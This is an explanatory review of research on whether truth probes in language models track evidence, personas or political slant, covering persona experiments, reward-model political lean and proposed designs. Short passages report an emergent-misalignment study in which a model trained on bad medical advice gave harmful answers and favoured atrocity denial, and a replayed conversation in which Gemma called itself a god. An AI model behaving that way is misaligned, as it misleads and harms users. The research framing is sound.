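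Kozlowski and colleagues also have some evidence that a persona changes how the model's representations relate to each other, not only which reply it selects. They pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along one axis, such as soft to hard, while asking whether a word was closer to "good" or "bad". The side effects on these answers correlated more strongly with the persona's own arrangement of concepts (0.59 for the liberal and 0.74 for the conservative) than with the opposite persona's (0.44 and 0.57). But this experiment tested associations between common words, and they again intervened at the token that produces the answer.

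### Fifteen characters from the past

A cleaner test needs claims that are certainly false and a persona who would certainly believe them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they had a language model write 120 false claims that people in the character's era believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that they rejected. For Darwin, one of the believed claims is that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks truth should score them alike.

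They gave Llama 3.3 70B each character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the prompt, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning gave the model extra training on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a deeper method, started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then to describe itself in character.

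With the system prompt, the model gave in-character answers to every question about details such as its name, birthplace and era. After persona fine-tuning, it did so 98.4% of the time.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained their probes on 1,600 statements from Marks and Tegmark, then applied them at the final token of each new statement in the user's message. This token comes before the model begins its reply, so the coming answer should have influenced the probe readings less than in the political experiment. They report similar results when the statement appeared in the model's own turn.

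### The calibrated scale

Extra training can shift all of a probe's scores, so Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained a new probe on each altered model and put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

Rescaling sets the average score of false statements to 0 and of true statements to 1. If raw scores average −2 for false statements and +3 for true ones, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.2.

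The table gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. The shifts are on the calibrated scale, and the percentages come from separate tests of the model's behaviour.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
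| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that people of the era believed averaged 0.43, and claims that were true both then and now averaged 0.86. The falsehoods had risen by 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. Without a persona, falsehoods that people of the era rejected scored nearly the same, so the starting score isn't evidence that the model already partly represented beliefs such as the aether as true. Both sets of falsehoods may sound more plausible than the false statements used to set the scale's zero.

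For comparison, the experiment also included a different kind of change, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Here the examples were bad medical advice, and after training, 6% of the Llama model's answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned, compared with none before. The +0.28 is the average shift for two kinds of false claim, those denying historical atrocities and those praising the people responsible. Neither has an obvious connection with medical advice, so the training changed more than the answers it directly taught.

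The truth direction also turned during this training. The cosine between the probes' directions before and after was 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning (1 would mean no turn). When Sturgeon, Africa and Black scored the misaligned model with the original probe and scale, the shift for atrocity denial grew from +0.29 to +0.48, which suggests that the retrained probe did not produce the shift by measuring something new.

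The +0.124 for Open Character Training is harder to compare with the other figures. Elsewhere, the paper describes it as a gap between two changes:

gap = (change for claims the era believed) − (change for claims the era rejected).

The Open Character Training figure comes from layer 30, while the emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the gap for Open Character Training is +0.201, and on the same measure persona fine-tuning is within 0.04 of zero. The Open Character Training gap also depends on the probe. At layer 56, it falls to +0.04 with the original probe and scale, but is +0.39 with the original direction and a recalibrated scale. All the Open Character Training values are positive, so the training probably moved the believed falsehoods towards "true", but the size of the move is uncertain.

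### A selective effect under prompting

A system prompt is the closest match to the political experiment. It lowered the uncalibrated probe scores for every kind of statement. At layer 30, scores fell by 2.38 for simple truths, 1.88 for falsehoods that people in the persona's era rejected, and only 0.91 for falsehoods they believed. The overall drop may have little to do with belief, since chat formatting alone shifts the scores.

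The selective effect is the smaller fall for believed claims. At layer 56, the uncalibrated gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.46 for 32 biographical facts, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning and +0.56 for Open Character Training. Under the system prompt, the gap was positive for all 15 characters. These figures cannot be compared with the +0.28 for emergent misalignment, because the size of a raw gap depends on how far apart true and false statements lie on that scale. Sturgeon, Africa and Black describe the effect as a small shift that leaves the believed falsehoods close to the rejected ones. In Qwen 3 8B, where the corresponding figure appears to be calibrated, the system prompt produced a gap of +0.033, and 6 of the 15 characters showed no positive gap.

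Some of the effect may not depend on using facts about the right character. In Llama at layer 30, a character's own biographical facts gave a raw gap of +0.88, facts about the other characters' lives gave +0.67, and general Wikipedia-style facts gave +0.33. Facts about Ada Lovelace might therefore produce much of the model's shift toward what Herodotus believed. In Qwen, only the matching facts gave a positive gap.

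If a model had really adopted a Victorian's view of the world, probe readings should fall for modern truths that the Victorians rejected. Neither prompting nor persona fine-tuning lowered them significantly, though the topics in that comparison weren't closely matched. Open Character Training did lower them when Sturgeon, Africa and Black used a retrained probe, and the model trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

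One of the paper's own checks makes the layer 30 results less certain. The probes were trained on plain text, but the statements with personas were in chat format. On chat-formatted statements, the plain-text probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30.

### Standing by a claim

The percentages in the table help show whether a model treats a false claim as more than part of a role. In the challenge test, Sturgeon, Africa and Black wrote a claim into the model's turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model then judged whether the model defended the claim. In the reasoning test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it.

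After persona fine-tuning, the models defended 64.9% of the claims that were true both then and now, but only 14.2% of the believed falsehoods and 0.5% of the rejected ones. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so breaking character doesn't fully explain the low rate. When challenged, the models were more likely to defend believed falsehoods with higher readings, defending about 7% of those one standard deviation below the average reading and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This modest relationship suggests that the readings contain some information about how the model will treat a claim.

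The 56% figure for emergent misalignment needs more caution. It covers false claims in 13 categories, and the model also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, even though the readings for those claims barely moved. Some of this may be a tendency to defend whatever it has just said, although it defended only 35% of true claims.

These tests don't measure how often a character would affirm a particular falsehood if asked directly, so the model's readings for some claims could have stayed low because the character wouldn't have endorsed them.

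### Endorsement and truth

Sturgeon, Africa and Black also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people in an era believed from those they rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, so the activations contained considerable information about what each character would endorse. This endorsement direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, which is closer to perpendicular than two random directions would typically be.

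Nearly perpendicular probes can still give closely related scores, so the scores are better evidence than the angle between the probes. Without a persona, the truth probe gave an average raw score of −1.10 to the falsehoods the character believed and −0.97 to those the character rejected, compared with +0.41 for claims that were true in both eras. The probe therefore wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

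That is encouraging for truth probes, but it is easier to separate truth from what people used to believe than from what partisans agree with today. Modern text that mentions the aether usually says the theory was wrong, while the model may not have learned an equally clear answer about partisan claims.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

Other experiments found much larger changes than those for the historical characters. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, with yes-or-no questions. They supplied both possible answers to each question and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure was the total, over all the questions, of

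(score for the correct answer) − (score for the wrong answer).

A question adds 5 to the total if the probe scores the correct answer 3 and the wrong one −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are swapped.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. An ordinary probe's total went from positive to negative, so the probe may have been following the answer that the situation called for. To prevent this, they trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, with the factually correct answers always labelled correct.

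The new probes kept working on general facts after long conversations, but their scores still reversed on the subject of the conversation. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't taken part in either. Lampinen and colleagues replayed existing scripts as if it had. Its own answers changed in much the same way as the readings:

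| Questions | Correct answers, no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The label "correct" is debatable for some of the consciousness questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The chakras questions are less ambiguous, and the model's answers to them reversed completely.

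In a third script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings went back and forth as Gemma took each side. When the user instead asked for a science fiction story, the readings on its subject changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in its knowledge. The readings also moved partly back after one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier statements about chakras.

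The return to earlier readings is good evidence that the conversation didn't erase what the model knew. It doesn't fully decide between the two explanations, because a role could temporarily change what the model represents as true. The readings are taken at the supplied "Yes" or "No", where the model isn't about to choose an answer, but its activations may still encode whether the supplied answer suits the role. The opposite-day training removes one way this could affect the probe, but a role that builds up over a conversation may look different inside the model from an instruction to reverse every answer.

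### Premises that should and shouldn't matter

Some probe readings should change with context, because a model that represents truth well should treat a claim as more likely when the prompt supplies evidence for it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues tested this with answers to school science questions, some preceded by premises. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. These premises contradict the answer "June".

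A logistic regression probe trained on examples without premises was applied at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Its average reading was 50% with no premise, 78% with supporting premises and 24% with contradicting ones. When the same premises were labeled incorrect in the prompt, the average was 59% for supporting premises and 41% for contradicting ones.

The probe also responded to text that was not evidence. Random characters in place of the premises typically moved the reading 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated statements 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to about 0.5 and 0.6 at its most accurate layer.

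Some of the movement under a persona could come from this general sensitivity to the preceding text. But that sensitivity can't easily explain the political results, because two almost identical instructions moved the same claims in opposite directions.

Schouten and colleagues also have evidence that truth directions affect the model's processing before it gives an answer. When they shifted the activations of the premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, probe readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for answers the premises supported and rose for answers they contradicted. At least part of what these probes detect therefore affects how the model judges later claims. In OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions was more likely to treat a premise as true, even when this conflicted with its own assessment. A chat model might treat a role's assumptions similarly, though Schouten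 and colleagues didn't test personas.

### When the prompt asks for an answer

Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions across every layer, nine tasks and several instructions, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Three tasks used simple facts about cities, negations of those facts, and pairs of them. Three more required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". The last three used arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

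Probes for the simple facts became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer counts improved much later. Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. One trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Many political claims require a model to combine several facts, so a probe trained on simple facts could miss the model's assessment of those claims.

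Their comparison of instructions tests the effect of the coming answer more directly. They put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the instruction. Changing the colon to a full stop made little difference, but when they removed "Answer" and kept the question, the direction closely matched the original.

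Asking the model to judge the statement was therefore not enough to change the direction. The direction changed when the prompt also included a cue for the reply. The cue moves the probe to a later token, so the position alone could explain the change. Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, though less. Still, the result is evidence that a truth probe at the start of a reply can measure something different from one at the end of a statement.

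### Why the political shifts look larger

Several differences between the two persona experiments could account for their results.

| | Historical characters | Political personas |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Position of the reading | End of the statement | End of the prompt, just before the reply |
| Claims | Settled and false | Settled, unsettled and mixed with values |
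| Main comparison | Persona against no persona | One persona against its opposite |

Model size alone is a weak explanation. Larger models might resist a role better because their knowledge is firmer, but Kozlowski and colleagues also tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. The differences between the two personas' word associations were very similar across their eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. When Lampinen and colleagues compared three sizes of Gemma 3, the readings changed most in the 27-billion-parameter model and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter model.

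The position of the reading could explain much more. If a persona mainly affects the coming answer, its influence should be stronger just before the reply than at the end of the statement, and the two studies together fit that pattern. The pattern isn't proof, because the model has already processed the persona instruction by the end of the statement and could be preparing its response there. A much better comparison would test the same political claims at both positions under the same persona, which none of these experiments did.

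Whether the claims are settled could matter just as much. The reading for an old scientific error such as the aether starts well on the "false" side. The reading for an unsettled claim may start near 50%, where the same change in score has a larger effect. Adding 0.86 to the score raises a reading of 50% to 70%, but raises a reading of 5% only to 11%. Some of the political results fit this account, since many conservative-side claims still read as false under the conservative persona. The chakras conversation shows that a reading can shift even when the claim has a clear answer, but a long conversation in which the model has apparently committed to a position may influence the reading more than one sentence in a system prompt does.

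The choice of comparison also exaggerates the contrast. Switching from a liberal to a conservative persona combines two shifts in opposite directions, while the historical experiment measures only one. Comparing raw scores can't correct for this, because they come from probes with different training data and different penalties on large weights.

For settled claims, the evidence suggests that a prompted persona mainly changes what the model is about to say, while deeper training can change what it represents as true. For unsettled claims, the model may have no firm assessment independent of the persona. It may have learned only what each side would answer, in which case even a better probe would not find a separate representation of truth.

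## Does training for truth on apolitical facts produce a political lean?

A model trained only to prefer true statements to false ones, on facts with almost no political content, can come to prefer left-leaning political statements to right-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues assigned no persona and found this preference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data they tried. They tested reward models rather than truth probes, and built them from 2023 Pythia models, which are small and dated by current standards. The result still matters for truth probes because researchers train them on the same kind of labelled facts.

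### Rewarding truth

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of texts, so that the text people preferred gets the higher score, or reward. Fulay and colleagues replaced human preference with truth, pairing true statements with false ones. The usual loss for such a pair is

loss = −log σ(r_true − r_false),

where r is the reward and σ is the same sigmoid function that probes use. The term σ(r_true − r_false) is the probability that the model assigns to the true statement being the better of the two. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

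The true and false statements came from four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions.
- FEVER, a set of claims about people, films and other subjects based on Wikipedia, such as "Usain Bolt is a person who sprints."
- SciQ, a set of science questions. One pair contrasts the true statement that the ozone layer protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation with the false one that it protects the Earth from pollution.
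- A new set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, such as the falsehood that Saturn is the fourth planet from the Sun. When Fulay and colleagues checked several hundred, they judged 90% to 95% to be objectively true or false.

They then searched all four datasets for political content, using keywords from GPT-4, and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the others. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change, including a question about the main cause of recent global warming. They removed the political examples before training.

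They trained Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters five times on each dataset, using different training examples each time. To measure political lean, they used TwinViews, their collection of 13,855 left-right statement pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs, and they instructed it to keep the two sides similar in style and length. One pair on abortion sets "A woman should have the right to choose whether to have an abortion" against "Abortion should be illegal and considered as taking a human life".

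### Eleven cases out of twelve

If a coin toss decided which side got the higher average reward in each case, the left would get it in at least 11 of 12 cases only 0.3% of the time. But the cases aren't independent, because they share three base models, the same original training text and the same test statements. A quirk in any of these could affect most of the 12 at once.

The lean was usually greater in larger models. This trend is hard to interpret, partly because Fulay and colleagues trained all the weights of the smallest model but only a small set of added weights in the other two. The rewards from larger models may also span a wider range, which would widen the gap between left and right even if the preference were no stronger.

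Other studies disagree about whether larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties, and found that larger models' answers aligned more closely with left-leaning parties. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size made little difference to political lean among openly available models trained to follow instructions.

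Fulay and colleagues also tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences. All three leaned left, and the larger ones again leaned further left, though the models differed in training data and methods as well as size.

### The lean depends on the topic

To compare topics, they ran a regression that predicts a statement's reward from the model, the topic, the statement's political side and the combination of topic and side. A negative number means that left-leaning statements get higher rewards. For the truth-trained models, the main effect of political side is −0.050, and each topic has its own adjustment. The lean on a topic is the sum of the two. For labor unions, it is

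−0.050 + (−0.182) = −0.232.

The main effect for the existing reward models is −0.516. The table gives the totals for eight of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Adjustment, truth-trained | Total, truth-trained | Total, existing reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.182 | −0.232 (left) | −0.669 (left) |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 (left) | −0.538 (left) |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 (left) | −0.860 (left) |
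| Immigration | −0.051 | −0.101 (left) | −0.349 (left) |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 (left) | −1.371 (left) |
| Minimum wage | +0.036 | −0.014 (left) | −0.599 (left) |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 (right) | +0.125 (right) |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 (right) | −0.483 (left) |

The truth-trained models also slightly favour the right on education, healthcare and higher education. All three totals are below 0.03, and the adjustments have standard errors of about 0.02, so the lean on these topics may be close to zero.

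Most of these leans are small. Under the usual loss, a difference of 0.232 means the model gives the left-leaning statement about a 56% chance of being the better one. For the death penalty, the right-leaning statement gets about 54%. On climate change, the existing reward models' difference corresponds to about 80%.

The lean varies by topic, which suggests that much of it comes from what the model had already learned about each issue, or from how GPT-3.5 happened to phrase each side. If training for truth had only strengthened a general preference for the left, the lean should be similar on every topic.

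### Leftover politics and neutral training

Political examples that the search missed are an unlikely cause of the lean. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each dataset, and it too found very little political content. Any that remained would have had to push the models left on labor unions and right on the death penalty.

Training on data with no political content can also change a model's political answers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models further on four political datasets and four neutral ones. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a 62-question survey that produces a social score and an economic score. With four models, four datasets and two scores, there were 32 comparisons for each kind of data. The neutral data caused a significant shift in 26 of them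 and the political data in 24.

Those results concern survey answers, which also changed with the phrasing of the prompt, and they don't establish that neutral training moves models to the left. But they show why it matters that the reward model experiment had no comparison models trained on the same statements with the truth labels shuffled or reversed. If models trained on shuffled labels also leaned left, the lean would have little to do with truth. A rightward lean in models rewarded for falsehoods would be good evidence that the labels matter.

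### Writing style

False statements in a dataset may share a style with right-leaning statements. In FEVER, several false examples contain phrases such as "has only ever been" or "is incapable of". If right-leaning statements used similar wording more often than left-leaning ones, a reward model could score them lower for their wording alone.

Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler classifier, which counts single words and sequences of two or three words. They trained it on each dataset and applied it to the political pairs. If style explained the reward models' lean, this classifier should lean the same way. It did when trained on the facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the lean there. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to the reward models' results.

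This makes word choice an unlikely explanation for most of the lean, but a count of short word sequences misses subtler features of style. In the sample pairs, the left-leaning statement often describes a benefit, such as jobs from clean energy, while the right-leaning one describes a harm, such as wasted taxes. A neural model could respond to that difference in tone even if the two datasets share few words.

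### Associations from the original training text

The base Pythia models had no chat training, so any political associations they had before the experiment came from the Pile, the large text collection they were trained on. Training for truth could bring out these associations without adding any. For example, if careful, factual writing in the Pile tends to be sympathetic to labor unions, a reward model that learned to give higher scores to text resembling it would also give higher scores to pro-union statements, whether or not they were accurate. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who gave feedback on the paper, similarly told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations that are difficult to interpret and disentangle", and that training for one task can therefore bring out unintended biases.

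The best evidence that reward models inherit preferences in this way comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model using the same preference data and settings, then compared how the reward models ranked one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

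It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to narrow the gap substantially, and a gap between Qwen-based reward models and the others remained even then. The set of 4,000 generated facts and falsehoods makes only 2,000 pairs, which is probably too few to override what Pythia had already learned. But Christian and colleagues didn't test left against right, and Fulay and colleagues used only one family of base models, so nobody has shown that the political lean is inherited from the base model.

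### How slanted is the training text?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political slant of several open training datasets, including the Pile, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They excluded code and mathematics datasets, drew random samples from the rest, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

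| Collection | Used to train | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, chat training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
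| Preference data | OLMo 3, chat training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The Pile has the greatest imbalance of the four pretraining datasets, though about 94% of its sampled documents are neutral. The true imbalance may be greater, because the classifier identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones when tested on human-labelled news.

Ceron and colleagues also checked three of the collections, not including the Pile, without relying on the classifier's choice between left and right. They looked at which news outlets the documents it had marked as political came from. Of the documents from outlets on their list, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) are left-leaning, which partly explains the high share.

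The amount of left-leaning text doesn't by itself establish what a collection asserts about a particular issue. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model classify whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. These results can be compared, at least roughly, with the topics in the regression:

| Policy area | Documents in the Pile | Lean of the truth-trained reward models on a related topic |
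|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,061 support, 313 oppose | Climate change: −0.066 (left) |
| Free markets and deregulation | 611 support, 1,680 oppose | Taxation: +0.031 (right) |
| Policing and criminal justice ("law and order") | 1,140 support, 1,568 oppose | Death penalty: +0.151 (right) |
| Restrictions on immigration | 459 support, 533 oppose | Immigration: −0.101 (left) |

The reward models' leanings count against the simple explanation that rewards follow whichever side has more text in the Pile. If that were so, the models would favour the left on all four topics, and most strongly on climate change, but they don't. The comparison can't rule out an influence from the Pile, because the categories match only loosely. For example, a document about policing may not cover executions.

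Ceron and colleagues found a much closer match between training text and models' answers to 239 policy statements. For the OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 models, the correlation across the eight policy areas was between 0.88 and 0.96. For a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model it was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because many of the model's answers were invalid. These correlations don't establish that a model's own training text caused its answers, because the collections of training text are so alike (an average correlation of 0.96) that the answers would probably also match a collection the model wasn't trained on.

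Tests of base models don't settle the question either. *Only a Little to the Left* reports that base models have political scores around zero and shift to the left after training to follow instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations leaned left, though generally less than those of chat models. Base models often fail to follow a survey's instructions, so a score near zero could reflect inconsistent answers rather than balanced ones. A reward model only has to score a statement, so it might reveal associations that a survey misses.

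### Are the left-leaning statements better supported?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* cites the experiment to support its claim that respect for scientific facts moves models to the left. Some of the left-leaning statements are presumably better supported by evidence, and a more accurate model should give those a higher reward.

The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. If it were right, climate change should show one of the strongest leans, because the evidence strongly favours one side of the main factual dispute. But in the truth-trained models, the lean on climate is less than a third of the lean on labor unions, where most disputes concern values or uncertain economic effects. The rightward lean on the death penalty is more than twice as large as the leftward lean on climate, although researchers haven't settled whether executions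 deter murder.

The existing reward models' largest lean is on climate change (−1.371), which seems to fit the explanation better. But their lean on animal rights is almost as large (−1.359), and disagreements about animal rights are mostly about values.

Many of the statement pairs are also value claims. Most of the nine sample pairs that Fulay and colleagues print are about what the law or the government should do on matters such as abortion, marriage and family leave. Something other than truth must explain why one side of such a pair gets a higher reward.

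Even when a pair contains factual claims, the two statements often don't contradict each other. For example, investment in clean energy could create jobs while subsidies for it waste money. A model that gives one statement a higher reward than the other may represent both as true, or neither.

The pairs have no labels for accuracy, so the experiment can't establish how much of the lean is accurate. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticizes research on political bias for mostly measuring the positions that models appear to endorse, not whether ideology distorts their reasoning about checkable claims. It uses economic questions for which peer-reviewed studies supply the direction of the effect. None of these later papers repeats the original experiment with newer models.

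### From reward models to probes

A reward model usually ends with a linear step much like a probe's. It multiplies the final activation by a set of weights, so that r(x) = w · h(x). The average lean on a topic is then

w · (average activation for left-leaning statements − average activation for right-leaning statements).

If researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only w, the loss for each pair would be

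−log σ(w · [h(true) − h(false)]),

which is logistic regression on the difference between two activations. That reward model would be a truth probe. Fulay and colleagues, however, also changed the language model, so their training altered h as well as w. For the result to carry over, the unaltered model's activations would already have to place left-leaning statements further along the truth direction. A lean that appeared only because training changed the activations would not affect a probe.

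The reward models would also need to have learned something close to what a probe learns. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. This is a real possibility with Pythia, since Bao and colleagues found no consistent truth direction in weaker models. Newer chat models may have a clearer truth direction, but they have also had extra training on conversations, and the political part of OLMo 3's conversation data is even more one-sided than the Pile.

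If rewards and probe scores were on comparable scales, even the lean on labor unions would raise a probe's reading only from 50% to about 56%, which is far too little to account for the 86% median that Kozlowski and colleagues found for liberal-side claims without a persona. This comparison is rough because the rewards and probe scores come from different models with different training. A direct check would be to keep the largest Pythia model fixed, train only w on the same four datasets, and see whether the leans on labor unions and the death penalty remain.

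## Which experiments would tell evidence, consensus and slant apart?

Most experiments so far included few claims on which a party's position conflicts with the evidence, or didn't record which claims those were. Researchers have already run parts of some better designs.

### Crossing accuracy with political side

The basic design needs a set of settled claims in which true and false ones are equally common on the left and the right. Claims like those about warming, rent control, coal power and election fraud would fill its four groups. Give each claim an accuracy of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and a side of 1 if it is left-coded and 0 if it is right-coded. Then fit

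reading = b0 + b1·accuracy + b2·side.

Here b1 is the difference in probe score between true and false claims from the same side, and b2 is the difference between left-coded and right-coded claims that are equally accurate. If the probe follows the evidence, b1 should be large and b2 close to zero. If it follows agreement among Democrats, the reverse should hold. A mixture would make both positive. A term for accuracy times side would also help, by showing whether the probe sorts one party's claims well and the other's badly.

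If one side's claims are true more often in the test set, an accurate probe can look partisan. Suppose a probe gives every true claim a score of 90% and every false one 10%. The set has 100 left-coded claims, of which 80 are true, and 100 right-coded claims, of which 20 are true. The average score is 74% for the left and 26% for the right, a gap of 48 points, even though the probe's scores depend only on whether a claim is true.

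With perfect labels, the regression corrects this and gives b1 = 80 and b2 = 0. But fact-checkers make mistakes. If they mislabel a random 10% of each group, the averages become:

| Claims | Number | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left-coded, labelled true | 74 | 87.8% |
| Left-coded, labelled false | 26 | 34.6% |
| Right-coded, labelled true | 26 | 65.4% |
| Right-coded, labelled false | 74 | 12.2% |

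Now b1 is about 53 and b2 about 22, so the accurate probe appears to favour the left by 22 points. Of the 26 left-coded claims labelled false, 8 are true, and the probe correctly scores them as true. In a balanced set, the same error rate gives averages of 82% and 18% on both sides, and b2 returns to zero. Balancing the set doesn't help if the fact-checkers' mistakes favour one party, which is a reason to prefer claims with very strong evidence.

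A claim's partisan side alone can't separate partisan agreement from textual slant. Separating them requires replacing side in the regression with two measurements, the gap between the parties in a survey and the balance of assertions in the training text. The experiment also needs claims on which these measurements differ and a model whose training text is public.

Canavan and colleagues came closest to this design with their PolitiFact statements, but they compared each method's scores with the correctness labels and the political labels separately. The average score for each of the four combinations of correctness and political label would show whether the probes put left-wing statements on the "true" side. The experiment also needs a check that the model had learned the relevant facts.

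### Changing the words but not the fact

Opponents of the American estate tax often call it the death tax. "The estate tax raises less than 1% of federal revenue" and "The death tax raises less than 1% of federal revenue" are either both true or both false, so a probe that follows the evidence should score them the same, while one that responds to partisan vocabulary might score them differently.

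*PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test the answers of six language models. The study swapped individual words in German claims for euphemisms or dysphemisms (milder or harsher terms for the same thing). Both versions in each pair made the same factual claim with a different political connotation, and the models had to classify each as true or false. Judgemental words affected the verdicts more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and telling them to be objective didn't reduce it.

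Some apparent partisanship in truth probes could be a reaction to tone. If one side's claims contain more words like "massive" or "reckless", a probe that gives lower readings to harsh language will seem to favour the other side. A probe experiment should therefore include a neutral version of each claim as well as a left-loaded and a right-loaded one. If the probe reacts to tone, both loaded versions should get lower readings than the neutral one. If it reacts to partisan vocabulary, one party's wording should raise the reading and the other's should lower it, regardless of which side the fact supports.

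Word swaps need care, because a word like "reckless" adds a judgement to the claim, while "death tax" only renames a tax. Another option is to use short arguments instead of claims and exchange the parties' positions while keeping the logic the same. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on disputed evidence, so people from both parties should be able to agree on which arguments to label valid.

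### Finding a political direction and removing it

A more direct approach is to look for the model's representation of politics and measure how much it overlaps with the truth direction. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found such a representation using the voting records of American lawmakers. Political scientists summarise these records with a score called DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

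Kim and his co-authors prompted three models, including Llama 2 7B, to produce a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, a count that included the president. For every attention head, they fitted weights θ that predict a politician's score y from the head's activation x, by minimising

Σ(y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The most predictive heads were mostly in the middle layers, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. The same linear probes also predicted news outlets' slant when the models wrote in those outlets' voices. Shifting the heads' activations made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

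In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the political persona experiment. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a logistic regression at each layer to predict the party of each tweet's author. At layer 18, the probe had an AUROC of 0.945.

To test for conflation, a researcher would fit a political direction u and a truth direction w at the same layer and calculate the cosine between them. With u scaled to length 1, the next step is to remove it from each activation h,

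h′ = h − (h · u)u,

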